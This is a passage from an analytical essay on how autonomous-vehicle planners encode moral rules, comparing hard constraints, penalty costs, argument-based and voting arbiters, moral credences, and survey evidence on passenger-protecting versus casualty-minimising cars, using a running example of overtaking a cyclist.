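These simulations confirm that the solver finds the fastest plan that the designer's rules allow. They measure only how much time the rules add and don't estimate how many pedestrians slower driving would protect.

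### The overtaking example, constrained

In the overtaking example, take least delay as the task and apply each constraint to every manoeuvre separately.

| Constraints | Manoeuvres left | Choice | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Narrow pass, 2 s | 0 s |
| No crossing the line | Follow, narrow pass | Narrow pass, 2 s | 0 s |
| Harm outside at most 3 | Follow, wide pass | Wide pass, 5 s | 3 s |
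| Both of these | Follow | Follow, 40 s | 38 s |
| Both, and harm to occupants at most 2 | None | None | Undefined |

The line ban alone adds no time and the harm cap alone adds three seconds, but together they add 38 seconds. A regulator who measured each rule separately would badly underestimate their combined effect.

The delay a constraint adds also doesn't show what the constraint achieves. With the line ban added to the harm cap, the car follows instead of making the wide pass. It stays on its own side of the road, and harm to its occupants falls by half a point, but harm to people outside doubles from 1 point to 2. Both scores are under the cap, so the difference doesn't affect the planner's choice.

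### When the constraints leave nothing

Svegliato and colleagues call a system *unrealizable* if no policy satisfies its principle. They suggest that stakeholders who disagree might combine their principles, so that a policy has to satisfy all of them. Each added principle can shrink the set of moral policies but never enlarge it, so combining principles makes the system more likely to be unrealizable.

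Kolker and colleagues count this as a flaw and propose choosing the least unacceptable policy instead. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, regard it as a benefit because it gives developers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. Both views make sense at different times. If no acceptable policy exists during development, the developer can redesign the car or keep it off certain roads, but a car that replans ten times a second may run out of acceptable policies at 40 mph, when it still needs a steering command.

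Nashed and colleagues also tested how tolerances affect the outcome in a simulation of two lanes merging into one. A car with the right of way could continue or let another car in, and without a moral principle it always continued. One principle, modelled on Rawls's veil of ignorance, required the car's expected waiting time to be close to that of other drivers in the same situation, ignoring facts such as which lane each was in. When the lane was ignored, no policy satisfied this principle at tolerances below 1.69. At 1.69 or above, the car always continued, as it did without the principle. A version of the Golden Rule limits how much any other driver may lose. When the model included an extra risk of accidents, no policy satisfied this rule below a tolerance of around 0.5, and above that the car again always continued.

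A utilitarian principle always left at least one policy available, because some action always has the highest total benefit. As the principle's tolerance rose, the car went from always giving way, to sometimes giving way, to never giving way. These results cover only a tiny version of the problem and include only policies without randomness, so they don't show that the abrupt switch is typical.

For a car already on the road, there are several ways to repair an empty set.

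In the last row of the table, the two harm caps conflict even without the line ban, so lifting the ban would not help. Raising the occupants' cap from 2 to 2.5 would allow the car to follow, and raising the outside cap from 3 to 6 would allow the narrow pass. Someone has to decide whether the occupants or the people outside the car accept more risk.

The software can make this decision with slack variables, as Gerdes and Thornton (2016) recommend in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. When no option satisfies every constraint, the solver penalises each violation heavily, much as the TORC controller does. Following exceeds the occupants' cap by 0.5, and the narrow pass exceeds the outside cap by 3. The car therefore follows unless a point of excess harm to the occupants is penalised more than six times as heavily as a point of excess harm outside. The car never chooses the wide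 pass, because it exceeds the occupants' cap by more than following does and also crosses the line. Slack variables therefore reintroduce weights, but only when the constraints conflict.

The planner's choice depends on how the constraints are ranked. If people outside rank above the occupants, the planner drops the occupants' cap and follows. If the occupants rank higher, it makes the narrow pass. The choice also depends on the procedure for dropping constraints. Suppose the line ban ranks lowest, the occupants' cap next and the outside cap highest. A planner that drops constraints from the bottom up, without restoring any, ends up with only the outside cap and takes the wide pass. The method of Xiao and colleagues tries dropping the occupants' cap alone before it drops the line ban as well, so it keeps the line ban and follows.

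**Dropping as few values as possible** seems to require no ranking. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats each value as a true-or-false statement about the whole plan, such as "the car never crosses the line". A moral conflict exists when no plan makes all the statements true. A contraction is the set of values left after dropping enough of them that some plan can satisfy the rest. It is minimal in one sense if no other contraction keeps all the same values and more, and in another sense if none keeps a larger number.

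In the overtaking example, following the cyclist satisfies the line ban and the outside cap, while the narrow pass satisfies the line ban and the occupants' cap. Each satisfies two of the three values, so both are minimal in both senses. If the planner breaks the tie by least delay, it chooses the narrow pass, which exposes the cyclist to the highest harm in the table. Grandi and colleagues found the same problem with a robot that could satisfy either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open". Counting values ranks the two choices equally, so they sort the values into groups and rank the groups lexicographically.

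They also let the robot's task move up and down the ranking. For example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It normally asks the person to move, because not annoying people ranks above arriving on time. For an urgent delivery, the task moves up one level, so the robot sounds a loud horn instead. Near an operating theatre the horn is dangerous, and avoiding danger still outranks the task, so the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent. Svegliato and colleagues' design always ranks the task last. An ambulance might need a ranking that changes with urgency, like the hospital robot's.

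Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Comparing two finished plans is quick, so a planner with a short list of candidates avoids the difficulty. The model also assumes a known, static world in which actions have predictable results, and the researchers acknowledge that it is less suited to values that come in degrees, such as a cyclist's safety.

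When no option satisfies its constraints, the car can carry out a prepared fallback manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites a safe-stop supervisor that Krook and colleagues designed and formally verified in 2019. A fallback is fast and predictable, but it also gives some constraints priority over others. If the car's fallback is to stay behind the cyclist, it breaks the occupants' cap every time, so the designer has in effect ranked that cap last. The car could instead return control to the driver, but Gerdes and Thornton question whether it may ethically do so when it predicts a collision. A driver who has been doing something else may not have time to understand the situation.

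All four repairs therefore determine which value gives way. An explicit ranking lets outsiders see and dispute that decision, whereas a fallback can hide it in what looks like an ordinary safety feature. Keeping the car out of the situation is the only response that avoids ranking the constraints against one another, but it means giving up the task.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

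Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, had already connected these mathematical tools to moral theories. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, which resembles an optimiser minimising a cost. Deontological ethics judges acts by duties and rules, which resemble constraints. Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic law as a cost.

Part of the reason for using a constraint instead of a penalty is technical. A designer could make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a million times larger than the penalty for a sharp turn of the wheel, but penalties of such different sizes can make the solver unstable and produce extreme steering. A constraint requires the car to avoid the collision however hard it has to steer. One reason to prefer rules about collisions to rules about harm is that a car can recognise a cyclist more reliably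 than it can predict an injury. When the constraints conflict, the planner gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects.

They simulated this choice on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocked the car's lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which made the blockage longer for everyone behind. With a low cost on the centre line, as in a zone where passing is legal, it went round on the left. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, the car could use the shoulder instead. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports tests of these design choices on a real vehicle, on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. According to New Atlas, the car could cross the line as little as possible and pass uncomfortably close to the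 obstacle, or move well into the other lane.

Thornton used virtue ethics to help choose the weights for following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. In the earlier paper, a taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might keep farther from other people to reflect the medical duty to do no harm. This approach gives designers a reason to raise or lower a weight, but it doesn't determine by how much.

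Deciding what becomes a constraint and what becomes a cost is a moral judgement, although technical facts rightly influence it. Gerdes and Thornton justify treating traffic law as a cost by pointing to human drivers, who roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to get past parked cars. This is evidence of how people drive, but whether a manufacturer may program a whole fleet to do the same is a question about the authority of the law, and they admit to finding the idea somewhat unsettling. Their collision rule also has a moral drawback, since it puts avoiding a minor injury to a pedestrian above preventing any amount of property damage. They think society might accept that in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

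Making a principle a constraint mainly shows how firmly the designer wants the car to follow it, not which moral theory it comes from. A cap on expected harm is a constraint on consequences, and a consequentialist could support a flat ban on crossing the line because cars estimate risk badly. In Svegliato and colleagues' design, violations of prima facie duties add up like costs until they reach the tolerance. *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation* bases the boundaries between two autonomous vehicles on deontological ethics, then examines how they affect safety and comfort during overtaking.

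The overtaking example changes if the line ban becomes a penalty added to the delay, while the cap of 3 points on harm to people outside the car stays in place. Following the cyclist then counts as 40 seconds of delay, and the wide pass counts as 5 seconds plus the penalty for four seconds over the line. The car takes the wide pass if the penalty for each second over the line is less than 8.75 seconds of delay. If the ban is a constraint instead, the car stays behind the cyclist even when that takes an hour. Gerdes and Thornton would vary the penalty with the road, keeping it high where the car cannot see far enough to detect oncoming traffic in time.

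## What happens when several moral reasoners judge the same manoeuvre?

A car that must obey every stakeholder's principle at once may have no permitted manoeuvre. Some designers instead build the disagreement into the software and resolve it one decision at a time. They give each moral theory or stakeholder its own moral reasoner, a module that judges manoeuvres from that standpoint. An arbiter then uses these judgements to choose one manoeuvre.

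Every reasoner receives the same predictions of what each candidate manoeuvre would do to everyone nearby, and returns a verdict, a ranking, a score or an argument. The reasoners need no common unit, so one can apply a flat rule about solid lines while another calculates expected harm. The hard part is reconciling their outputs, which is left to an arbiter, and the published designs differ mainly in how the arbiter does this.

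### Verdicts that diverge

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, turned three ethical frameworks into formulas and applied them to a dilemma they devised. A military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied munitions factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher while the missile harms the civilians.

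Each formula returns "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined". The utilitarian formula compares the good results of the two decisions, then the bad results, and accepts a decision only if it does better on both. The deontological formula accepts any decision that the designer has not labelled bad, whatever its results. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional test for acts with both good and bad effects, requires that the decision itself is not bad, that the bad effects are not the means to the good ones, and that the bad effects are in proportion to the good ones.

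| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the civilians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how the formula compares effects |

No decision satisfies all three frameworks. The utilitarian verdicts also depend on the designer ranking human safety above goods. Without that ranking, the formula cannot compare a civilian with a factory, and it returns "undetermined" for both decisions.

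Under the doctrine of double effect, shielding the civilians is unacceptable because the loss of the drone is the means of saving them. Bonnemains and colleagues find this odd, and ask whether a machine's sacrifice should not be expected when a human life is at risk. The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the proportionality rule is written. If every bad effect must be in proportion to at least one good effect, the decision passes, because the team assumes that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory. If every good effect must have a bad effect in proportion to it, the decision fails, because harming people is out of proportion to keeping a drone intact. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from the programming and not from moral philosophy.

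The same formula would give a strange result for the overtaking example. If the designer lists crossing the solid line as a bad effect, the wide pass fails, because crossing the line is the means of getting past. The narrow pass meets that condition, because the danger to the cyclist is a side effect, so only the proportion test could reject it. The formula contains only a list of effects marked good or bad, so it can't reflect what defenders of the doctrine would say, which is that the doctrine was never about road markings.

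Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that a single framework is not enough. They leave how to combine the verdicts to future work, and mention voting, game theory and multi-criteria methods.

### Arguments between stakeholders

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose an arbiter that works with arguments. Each stakeholder, such as the owner, the manufacturer or the legal system, has a software representative called an avatar, which supplies norms and the reasons behind them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the design needs avatars because a machine may have to decide in real time, when stakeholders cannot send it messages.

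One argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion, disputing a premise, or denying that the premise supports the conclusion. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) gives the standard definitions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it counter-attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The arbiter accepts the arguments in a preferred extension and acts on their conclusions.

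Suppose three avatars argue about the wide pass:

- The cyclist's avatar argues for it, because it puts people outside the car at the least risk.
- The road authority's avatar argues against it, because it crosses a solid line.
- The passenger's avatar argues that the ban does not apply, because the law lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, as one of Suryana and colleagues' experts said of British law.

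If the cyclist is riding at 8 mph, nothing attacks the passenger's argument, so the authority's argument fails and the car takes the wide pass without anyone having to rank harm against the law. If the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, that observation defeats the passenger's argument. The other two arguments now attack each other and each belongs to its own preferred extension, so the arbiter needs something else to choose between them.

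The 2018 design then uses a ranking of values. In its worked example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. One preferred extension supports alerting them and another supports not alerting them. The design has two methods of extending the ranking from single values to sets of values. When legality is ranked highest, one method selects the extension that supports alerting the police, while the other keeps both. Liao and colleagues write that they do not want to put the law above the manufacturer's image every time, but their tie-break still relies on a value ranking they take as given.

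*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a longer version of the design. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes its procedure in three steps. Jiminy first checks how the arguments relate to one another. If that does not resolve the dilemma, it combines the stakeholders' norms, since their joint knowledge may resolve it. If that also fails, it applies rules that determine which stakeholder prevails in the given context. This reserves priorities for the cases that need them, and it handles exceptions to rules far better than a weight on the solid line could. But someone has to write down the norms and exceptions in advance, and the example is a house, where a decision can take minutes. Jeromela's thesis models a moral dilemma about autonomous vehicles, but as a graph of arguments and not in a driving system.

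### Votes that run in a circle

Voting requires less of the reasoners, because each only has to rank the manoeuvres. In the overtaking example, one reasoner might rank them by total harm, another by the law and then by harm to people outside the vehicle, and a third by delay.

| Reasoner | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Wide pass (4) | Follow (4.5) | Narrow pass (7) |
| Law, then harm outside | Follow | Narrow pass | Wide pass |
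| Delay | Narrow pass (2 s) | Wide pass (5 s) | Follow (40 s) |

A majority vote on each pair gives:

| Pair | For the winner | Against | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass or follow | Harm, delay | Law | Wide pass, 2–1 |
| Follow or narrow pass | Harm, law | Delay | Follow, 2–1 |
| Narrow pass or wide pass | Law, delay | Harm | Narrow pass, 2–1 |

A majority prefers the wide pass to following, following to the narrow pass, and the narrow pass to the wide pass. These preferences form a cycle even though each reasoner's ranking is consistent, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever manoeuvre the arbiter compares last wins, as in the cycle that a tolerance produced among three gaps.

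Awarding points for each place in the rankings produces a tie, because every manoeuvre comes first once, second once and third once. So does any rule that treats the three reasoners alike and the three manoeuvres alike. Giving the reasoners unequal votes does little to help pairwise voting. If each has less than half the votes, any two still outvote the third and the cycle remains. If one has more than half, it decides every case alone.

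The arbiter could instead let each reasoner vote for every manoeuvre it rates as acceptable. If the harm reasoner allows a total of up to 5 points, the law reasoner allows no time over the line, and the delay reasoner allows up to a minute, following gets all three votes. These limits work like a set of constraints and have the same weakness, which is that they can rule out every manoeuvre. If the delay reasoner allows only half a minute, every manoeuvre gets exactly two votes again.

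In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) use answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. For each visitor, their system estimates weights on features of the outcomes, such as how many people are in danger and how old they are. It averages these weights into one summary of all the voters, then applies a voting rule to that summary whenever the car faces a new dilemma. The researchers prove that, under their statistical model, a broad class of voting rules picks the option that scores highest on the averaged weights.

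No cycle can arise, because by that stage the vote has become a weighted sum. If half the voters care a great deal about the law and half don't care at all, the car uses a weight in between that none of them holds. The answers also concern deaths that are certain to happen, so they are little help in weighing seconds of delay or a slightly higher risk to a cyclist.

### Credences in moral theories

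In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) start from the idea that a designer may not know which moral theory is right, and so gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. Each available action gets a score under each theory. The simplest arbiter multiplies each score by the theory's credence, adds the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

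That sum makes sense only if the theories' scores are on the same scale, and no one knows how many broken promises under another theory equal one lost life under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two other methods. One gives each theory a budget of votes in proportion to its credence, and training determines how those votes are used. The other rescales each theory's values so that they vary by the same amount on average across the situations the agent meets, then weights them by credence. They tested both on versions of the trolley problem in small grid worlds. Under the vote budget, the theory with the higher credence could win regardless of how many people were on the track, whereas the rescaling method took that number into account.

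The overtaking example shows how much depends on the scale. A simpler version of rescaling gives the best manoeuvre in each reasoner's ranking a cost of 0 and the worst a cost of 1. The law reasoner has no scale to start from, since it only ranks, so suppose that it adds 10 points per second over the line to the harm outside. That gives 2 for following, 6 for the narrow pass and 41 for the wide pass. With equal credences, the costs are:

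| Manoeuvre | Total harm | Law, then harm outside | Delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Narrow pass | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Wide pass | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | **1.08** |

The car takes the wide pass. If each second over the line counts for 100 points instead of 10, the law reasoner's ranking stays the same, but its penalty for the narrow pass falls to 0.01. The sum for that manoeuvre falls to 1.01, and the car passes close to the cyclist instead. The original ranking does not determine whether 10 or 100 is correct.

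Adding an option that the car should never choose can also change its decision. With the 10 points unchanged, a fourth manoeuvre could be pulling over until the cyclist has gone, with the same harm as following and 400 seconds of delay. This is worse than following, but including it stretches the delay scale, so following's 40 seconds now count as 0.10 instead of 1. The sum for following drops to 0.26, and the car switches to following. Rescaling by the spread of the scores within the decision causes the same switch. Averaging over many situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, would dampen this effect, but the importance of delay would then depend on which roads the training covered.

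### Claims of road users

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the reasoning to people rather than theories. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which grows with the injury that a collision would cause. Each also has a *valence*, a rank for how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of person. A *moral profile* is the arbiter's rule for weighing up the claims of the passengers and everyone else:

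- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

The software calculates harm by multiplying the change in velocity in a collision by a vulnerability factor. It treats a collision as severe above a limit taken from accident research, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal crash between cars.

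The paper tests this on a simulated street. The car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall, and the pedestrian has the highest valence. The table shows what the car hits.

| Speed | Altruism | Egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | Wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | Pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the change in velocity is 23.1 metres per second for hitting the vehicle, 14.1 for the pedestrian and 14.2 for the wall, and Evans and colleagues count all three as severe. The profiles then switch priorities. The altruist minimises expected harm to its own passengers, so it hits the pedestrian, where that harm is 2.46, compared with 7.02 for the vehicle and 12.64 for the wall. The egoist minimises harm to others and hits the wall. At the lower speed, the collisions with the pedestrian and the wall are both below the severity limit, so the altruist puts others first and the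 egoist puts its own passengers first.

Someone who bought a car with an altruist setting would hardly expect it to run over a child at 54 km/h. The profiles follow their definitions, but a safety threshold inside a moral rule can reverse the rule when the potential harm is greatest.

Of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to a driving test, though the test is small. The simulation assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's position, fixed probabilities for where each action leads, and a single half-second decision before impact. Evans and colleagues call the work a "what if" study and say they do not prescribe these profiles. They also acknowledge that their example valences use age, which conflicts with the view of a German ethics commission, and that types of road user, such as cyclist and pedestrian, may be the only categories left.

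The 2020 method would not run behind the slow cyclist. It runs only when every available action endangers someone or breaks a traffic rule, and following the cyclist does neither in the required sense. If it did run, with severe harm starting at 2.75 points for the occupants and 5 for people outside the car, altruism would exclude the wide pass and egoism would exclude the narrow one. Both would choose following, so in this case the thresholds matter more than whether the car puts its occupants or people outside first. The team's 2023 planner does apply claims to ordinary driving, but as weights in a single score.

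### Do the values stay separate?

Supporters of these designs say that they preserve moral pluralism, the view that several moral considerations are valid and none replaces the others. Yaacov (2025) disputes this in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*. He argues that systems that consult several theories and then choose one for each decision collapse into monism, while systems that add up the theories' scores "flatten the moral landscape".

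Much of this objection is mathematically correct. A credence of 0.4 multiplies a reasoner's score just as a weight of 0.4 would, and averaging the weights of a million voters produces another set of weights. The Jiminy advisor and Ethical Valence Theory avoid adding everything up, but Jiminy needs priorities when the arguments don't settle the conflict, and Ethical Valence Theory needs thresholds and a ranking of people.

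A defender can reply that credences and weights mean different things even when the arithmetic is the same. A credence depends on arguments about which theory is right, whereas a weight is how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Rescaling also limits each reasoner's influence, so a theory that assigns enormous importance to its own concerns cannot dominate the decision. These are advantages for the people who set the numbers, but the car leaves the cyclist the same gap whether the numbers are credences or weights.

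A developer can test whether a reasoner contributes anything by removing it and seeing whether the choice changes. In the table of credence-weighted costs, removing the harm reasoner changes the choice from the wide pass to the narrow pass, and removing the delay reasoner changes it to following. Removing the law reasoner changes nothing. The result could differ on another road, so a developer could run the test over thousands of recorded scenes. A reasoner that almost never changes the outcome has little use beyond marketing.

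Several reasoners also offer less protection against error than several judges would, because they all rely on the same predictions. Suppose the perception software places the cyclist a metre too far to the side, and the estimated harm to people outside from the narrow pass falls from 6 points to 1.5. The narrow pass now has the lowest total harm, 2.5. The law reasoner also ranks it above following, since neither manoeuvre crosses the line and 1.5 is less than 2. It was already the quickest. Because of one wrong position, the three reasoners go from deadlock to unanimously choosing the manoeuvre that is most dangerous to the cyclist. Separate prediction software for each reasoner would make this less likely, but it would multiply what is often the most computationally demanding part of planning, and the predictors might share sensors and training data anyway.

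The strongest reason for keeping several reasoners may be the record they leave. A log could show that the car took the wide pass, that the law reasoner objected, and which argument overrode the objection. The Jiminy design draws its explanations from the argument graph. The system accepts an argument because it has rejected the arguments attacking it, and it names the arguments that defeated those attackers. A weighted-sum planner can also log its separate scores, but they don't show at what point anyone would have objected. Recorded objections show that point, and a regulator could use them to find roads where the same reasoner is repeatedly overruled. The log can't help the cyclist during the pass, and it helps later cyclists only if someone reads it and can change the arbiter.

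### Deliberating before the journey

The deliberative part of Yaacov's own proposal consists of large language models, which map what is morally at stake, discard arguments below a minimum moral standard, and weigh the rest. They are not limited to a fixed list of options, because they can also combine competing considerations into a new one. His example is a care robot that gives a confused patient minimal sedation along with gentle guidance and reassurance, a response that no single theory would have suggested. For a car behind the cyclist, the equivalent might be to follow for ten seconds and take the wide pass where the road straightens. An ordinary planner would also find that option if the candidates it considers extend far enough ahead.

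Because such deliberation is too slow for driving, Yaacov would use it to train a faster model that imitates its decisions. The fast model cannot justify what it does, so the slow model would reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. That explanation would describe how the slow model would have decided, so it would be wrong if the fast model had learned something else. The design also reintroduces weights, since the system learns how much each consideration counts in a given community.

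Yaacov describes the framework as a conceptual blueprint, so it can't yet be installed in a vehicle. He also discusses a 2025 system by Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan that scores each action from five moral perspectives and combines the scores. He objects that this method affects only how the system pursues a goal, never whether it should pursue that goal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* continues the discussion of Jiminy in 2026, but again uses the smart home as its example.

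### Switching between planning cycles

A car that replans ten times a second also runs its arbiter ten times a second, unless it is designed not to. With the three voting reasoners, an arbiter that switches whenever a majority prefers another manoeuvre would never settle, even if nothing on the road changed. It would start the wide pass, switch to the narrow pass because a majority prefers it, then switch to following for the same reason, and then back to the wide pass.

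Noise can cause the same behaviour without a voting cycle. Suppose the arbiter picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total harm, which is 4 points for the wide pass and 4.5 for following, and the estimates have the same random errors as in the ranking example, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Following will look better in about 12% of decisions, or roughly once a second. A car that keeps pulling out and dropping back is more dangerous than one that sticks to either manoeuvre, and the driver behind can't predict what it will do.

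Ecoffet and Lehman encountered a related problem in training. A theory will overrate an action if it assumes that it will also control every later step, because other theories may control those steps. The delay reasoner might support pulling out because its estimate assumes that the car will finish the pass, although the law reasoner will prevail a moment later and bring the car back. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore had each theory learn the value of actions based on the decisions that the theories make jointly.

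A *commitment rule* makes the current manoeuvre harder to replace. The arbiter might abandon the wide pass only if following looks at least one point better. With the errors above, such a switch would happen by chance about once in 5,000 cycles, or every eight minutes. The rule might instead set a minimum time between switches, or a point after which the car completes the manoeuvre unless there is an emergency. A designer could also call the arbiter only once per manoeuvre and leave the ten updates a second to an ordinary controller that follows the chosen plan.

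Commitment gives an advantage to whichever manoeuvre the car started first. If the voting arbiter may switch only by unanimous vote, the first choice stands, because no challenger gets all three votes. Designers must also decide which reasoners can use the emergency exception. When a lorry appears during the wide pass, the harm reasoner should be able to cancel the commitment at once, but if the delay reasoner can do so too, the car will go back to switching between manoeuvres. Deciding which reasoners may interrupt a manoeuvre means ranking them, at least for that purpose.

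## Can different vehicles carry different values?

A car with a single clear priority needs no arbiter, so a fleet could divide the values among its vehicles. Some cars would put people outside the car first, and others would put their occupants first. Much of the case for a mixed fleet rests on surveys in which people praised the first kind of car but wanted to buy the second.

### The car people praise and the car they would buy

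*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, averaging only 23% when it would save one.

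Another survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as moral. But their median likelihood of buying the car, on a 100-point scale, was 19 if it minimised casualties and 50 if it protected its passengers at all costs. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in the participants' own cars. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others.

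The finding has held up fairly well. Yoo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, reports that Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2022. Their participants were also most willing to buy the passenger-protecting car, although those who took a pedestrian's perspective preferred cars that minimise casualties. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a similar split. Participants in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger's role the least. The gap narrowed but did not close when the dilemma involved many pedestrians.

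Other results suggest that the preference depends on the question. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most people asked to program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians chose the pedestrians, though the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. The preference also depends on whether people imagine riding alone. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants in the original surveys who did so slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car, and that most cars carry only one person. All these answers are about imagined crashes, and nobody had to pay for a car, so they are weak evidence of what buyers would choose if the cars differed by two points of expected harm during an overtake.

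### What a floating conclusion supports

Yoo's dissertation, written at the University of Siena, proposes two types of vehicle to accommodate these divided preferences. Yoo justifies this partly with an idea from logic, the *floating conclusion*, which is a conclusion that conflicting lines of argument both support. In Yoo's version, one argument leads to a claim C and the other to "not C", but both also lead to a further claim D, which is the floating conclusion. Yoo's economic example is a government that spends more while the central bank tightens credit. The two policies conflict, but both are meant to produce sustainable growth.

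For cars, C means giving priority to people outside the vehicle, and "not C" means giving priority to its occupants. D is braking in a straight line, which Yoo adopts from Davnall's argument against swerving. Yoo infers that manufacturers can build the two priorities into separate vehicles, because both types of vehicle still share an acceptable conclusion.

The inference doesn't work, because both arguments support only braking. If both priorities lead the car to brake in the same way, one type of car would be enough. If they lead to different manoeuvres, the shared conclusion doesn't establish which manoeuvre is acceptable.

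Even a conclusion that different values share can be poorly supported. Yoo quotes the philosopher John Horty's warning that when two sources undermine each other, they also weaken the support each gives to their common conclusion. In the overtaking example, a car that prioritizes people outside it makes the wide pass, and a car that prioritizes its occupants makes the narrow one. Both arguments support overtaking the cyclist, which makes it a floating conclusion. But under the first car's values the narrow pass is too dangerous for the cyclist, and under the second car's values the wide pass is too dangerous for the occupants. Someone who accepted both objections would stay behind the cyclist.

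### A pedestrian and two types of car

Yoo has a second reason for wanting two types. If every car always stops for people in the road, pedestrians will learn to step out whenever they like, and traffic will crawl. Yoo takes this concern from a 2018 paper by Adam Millard-Ball and calls the result pedestrian supremacy. To prevent it, Yoo proposes keeping pedestrians unsure which type of car is coming.

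The occupants of a car are its insiders, and pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are its outsiders. Designers have to ask how many passengers should die to save one pedestrian, because a particular crash can involve any number of people on either side. Yoo suggests that they can avoid this question because the two groups die in nearly equal numbers, citing European Union figures for 2019 in which car occupants made up 44.2% of road deaths and these outsiders 44.8%.

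In the game, a pedestrian crosses the road illegally in front of a car. Both choose at the same moment whether to go or stop. The pedestrian's payoffs are:

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | a (collision) | c (the car yields) |
| Pedestrian stops | e (she yields) | e |

She prefers c to e and e to a, and a is negative. For both types of car, the best outcome is to go while she waits. Stopping is better than hitting her for the outsider-first car but worse for the occupant-first car, which therefore goes whatever she does.

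The pedestrian can't tell which type is approaching, but she knows that a share p of the cars are outsider-first. Yoo looks for *Bayesian Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of choices where nobody can expect to do better by changing only their own choice, given what they know. One equilibrium always exists, in which the pedestrian waits and both types of car go.

In the other possible equilibrium, she goes, the outsider-first car stops and the occupant-first car goes. Her expected payoff from going is then pc + (1 − p)a. Going is worthwhile if this is at least as good as waiting:

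pc + (1 − p)a ≥ e

a + p(c − a) ≥ e

p ≥ (e − a) / (c − a)

The right-hand side is the threshold share of outsider-first cars. Suppose waiting is worth e = 0 and being let across is worth c = 1. If a collision is as bad for her as one successful crossing is good, so that a = −1, the threshold is 1/2. If a = −10, it is about 0.91. If a = −1,000, which is still modest for a collision that could kill her, it is about 0.999.

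Yoo recommends keeping the share of outsider-first cars at or above the threshold. Public authorities could buy these cars to clean streets, carry tourists or take drunk people home. Yoo describes the equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses as the efficient one.

### The collision in the efficient equilibrium

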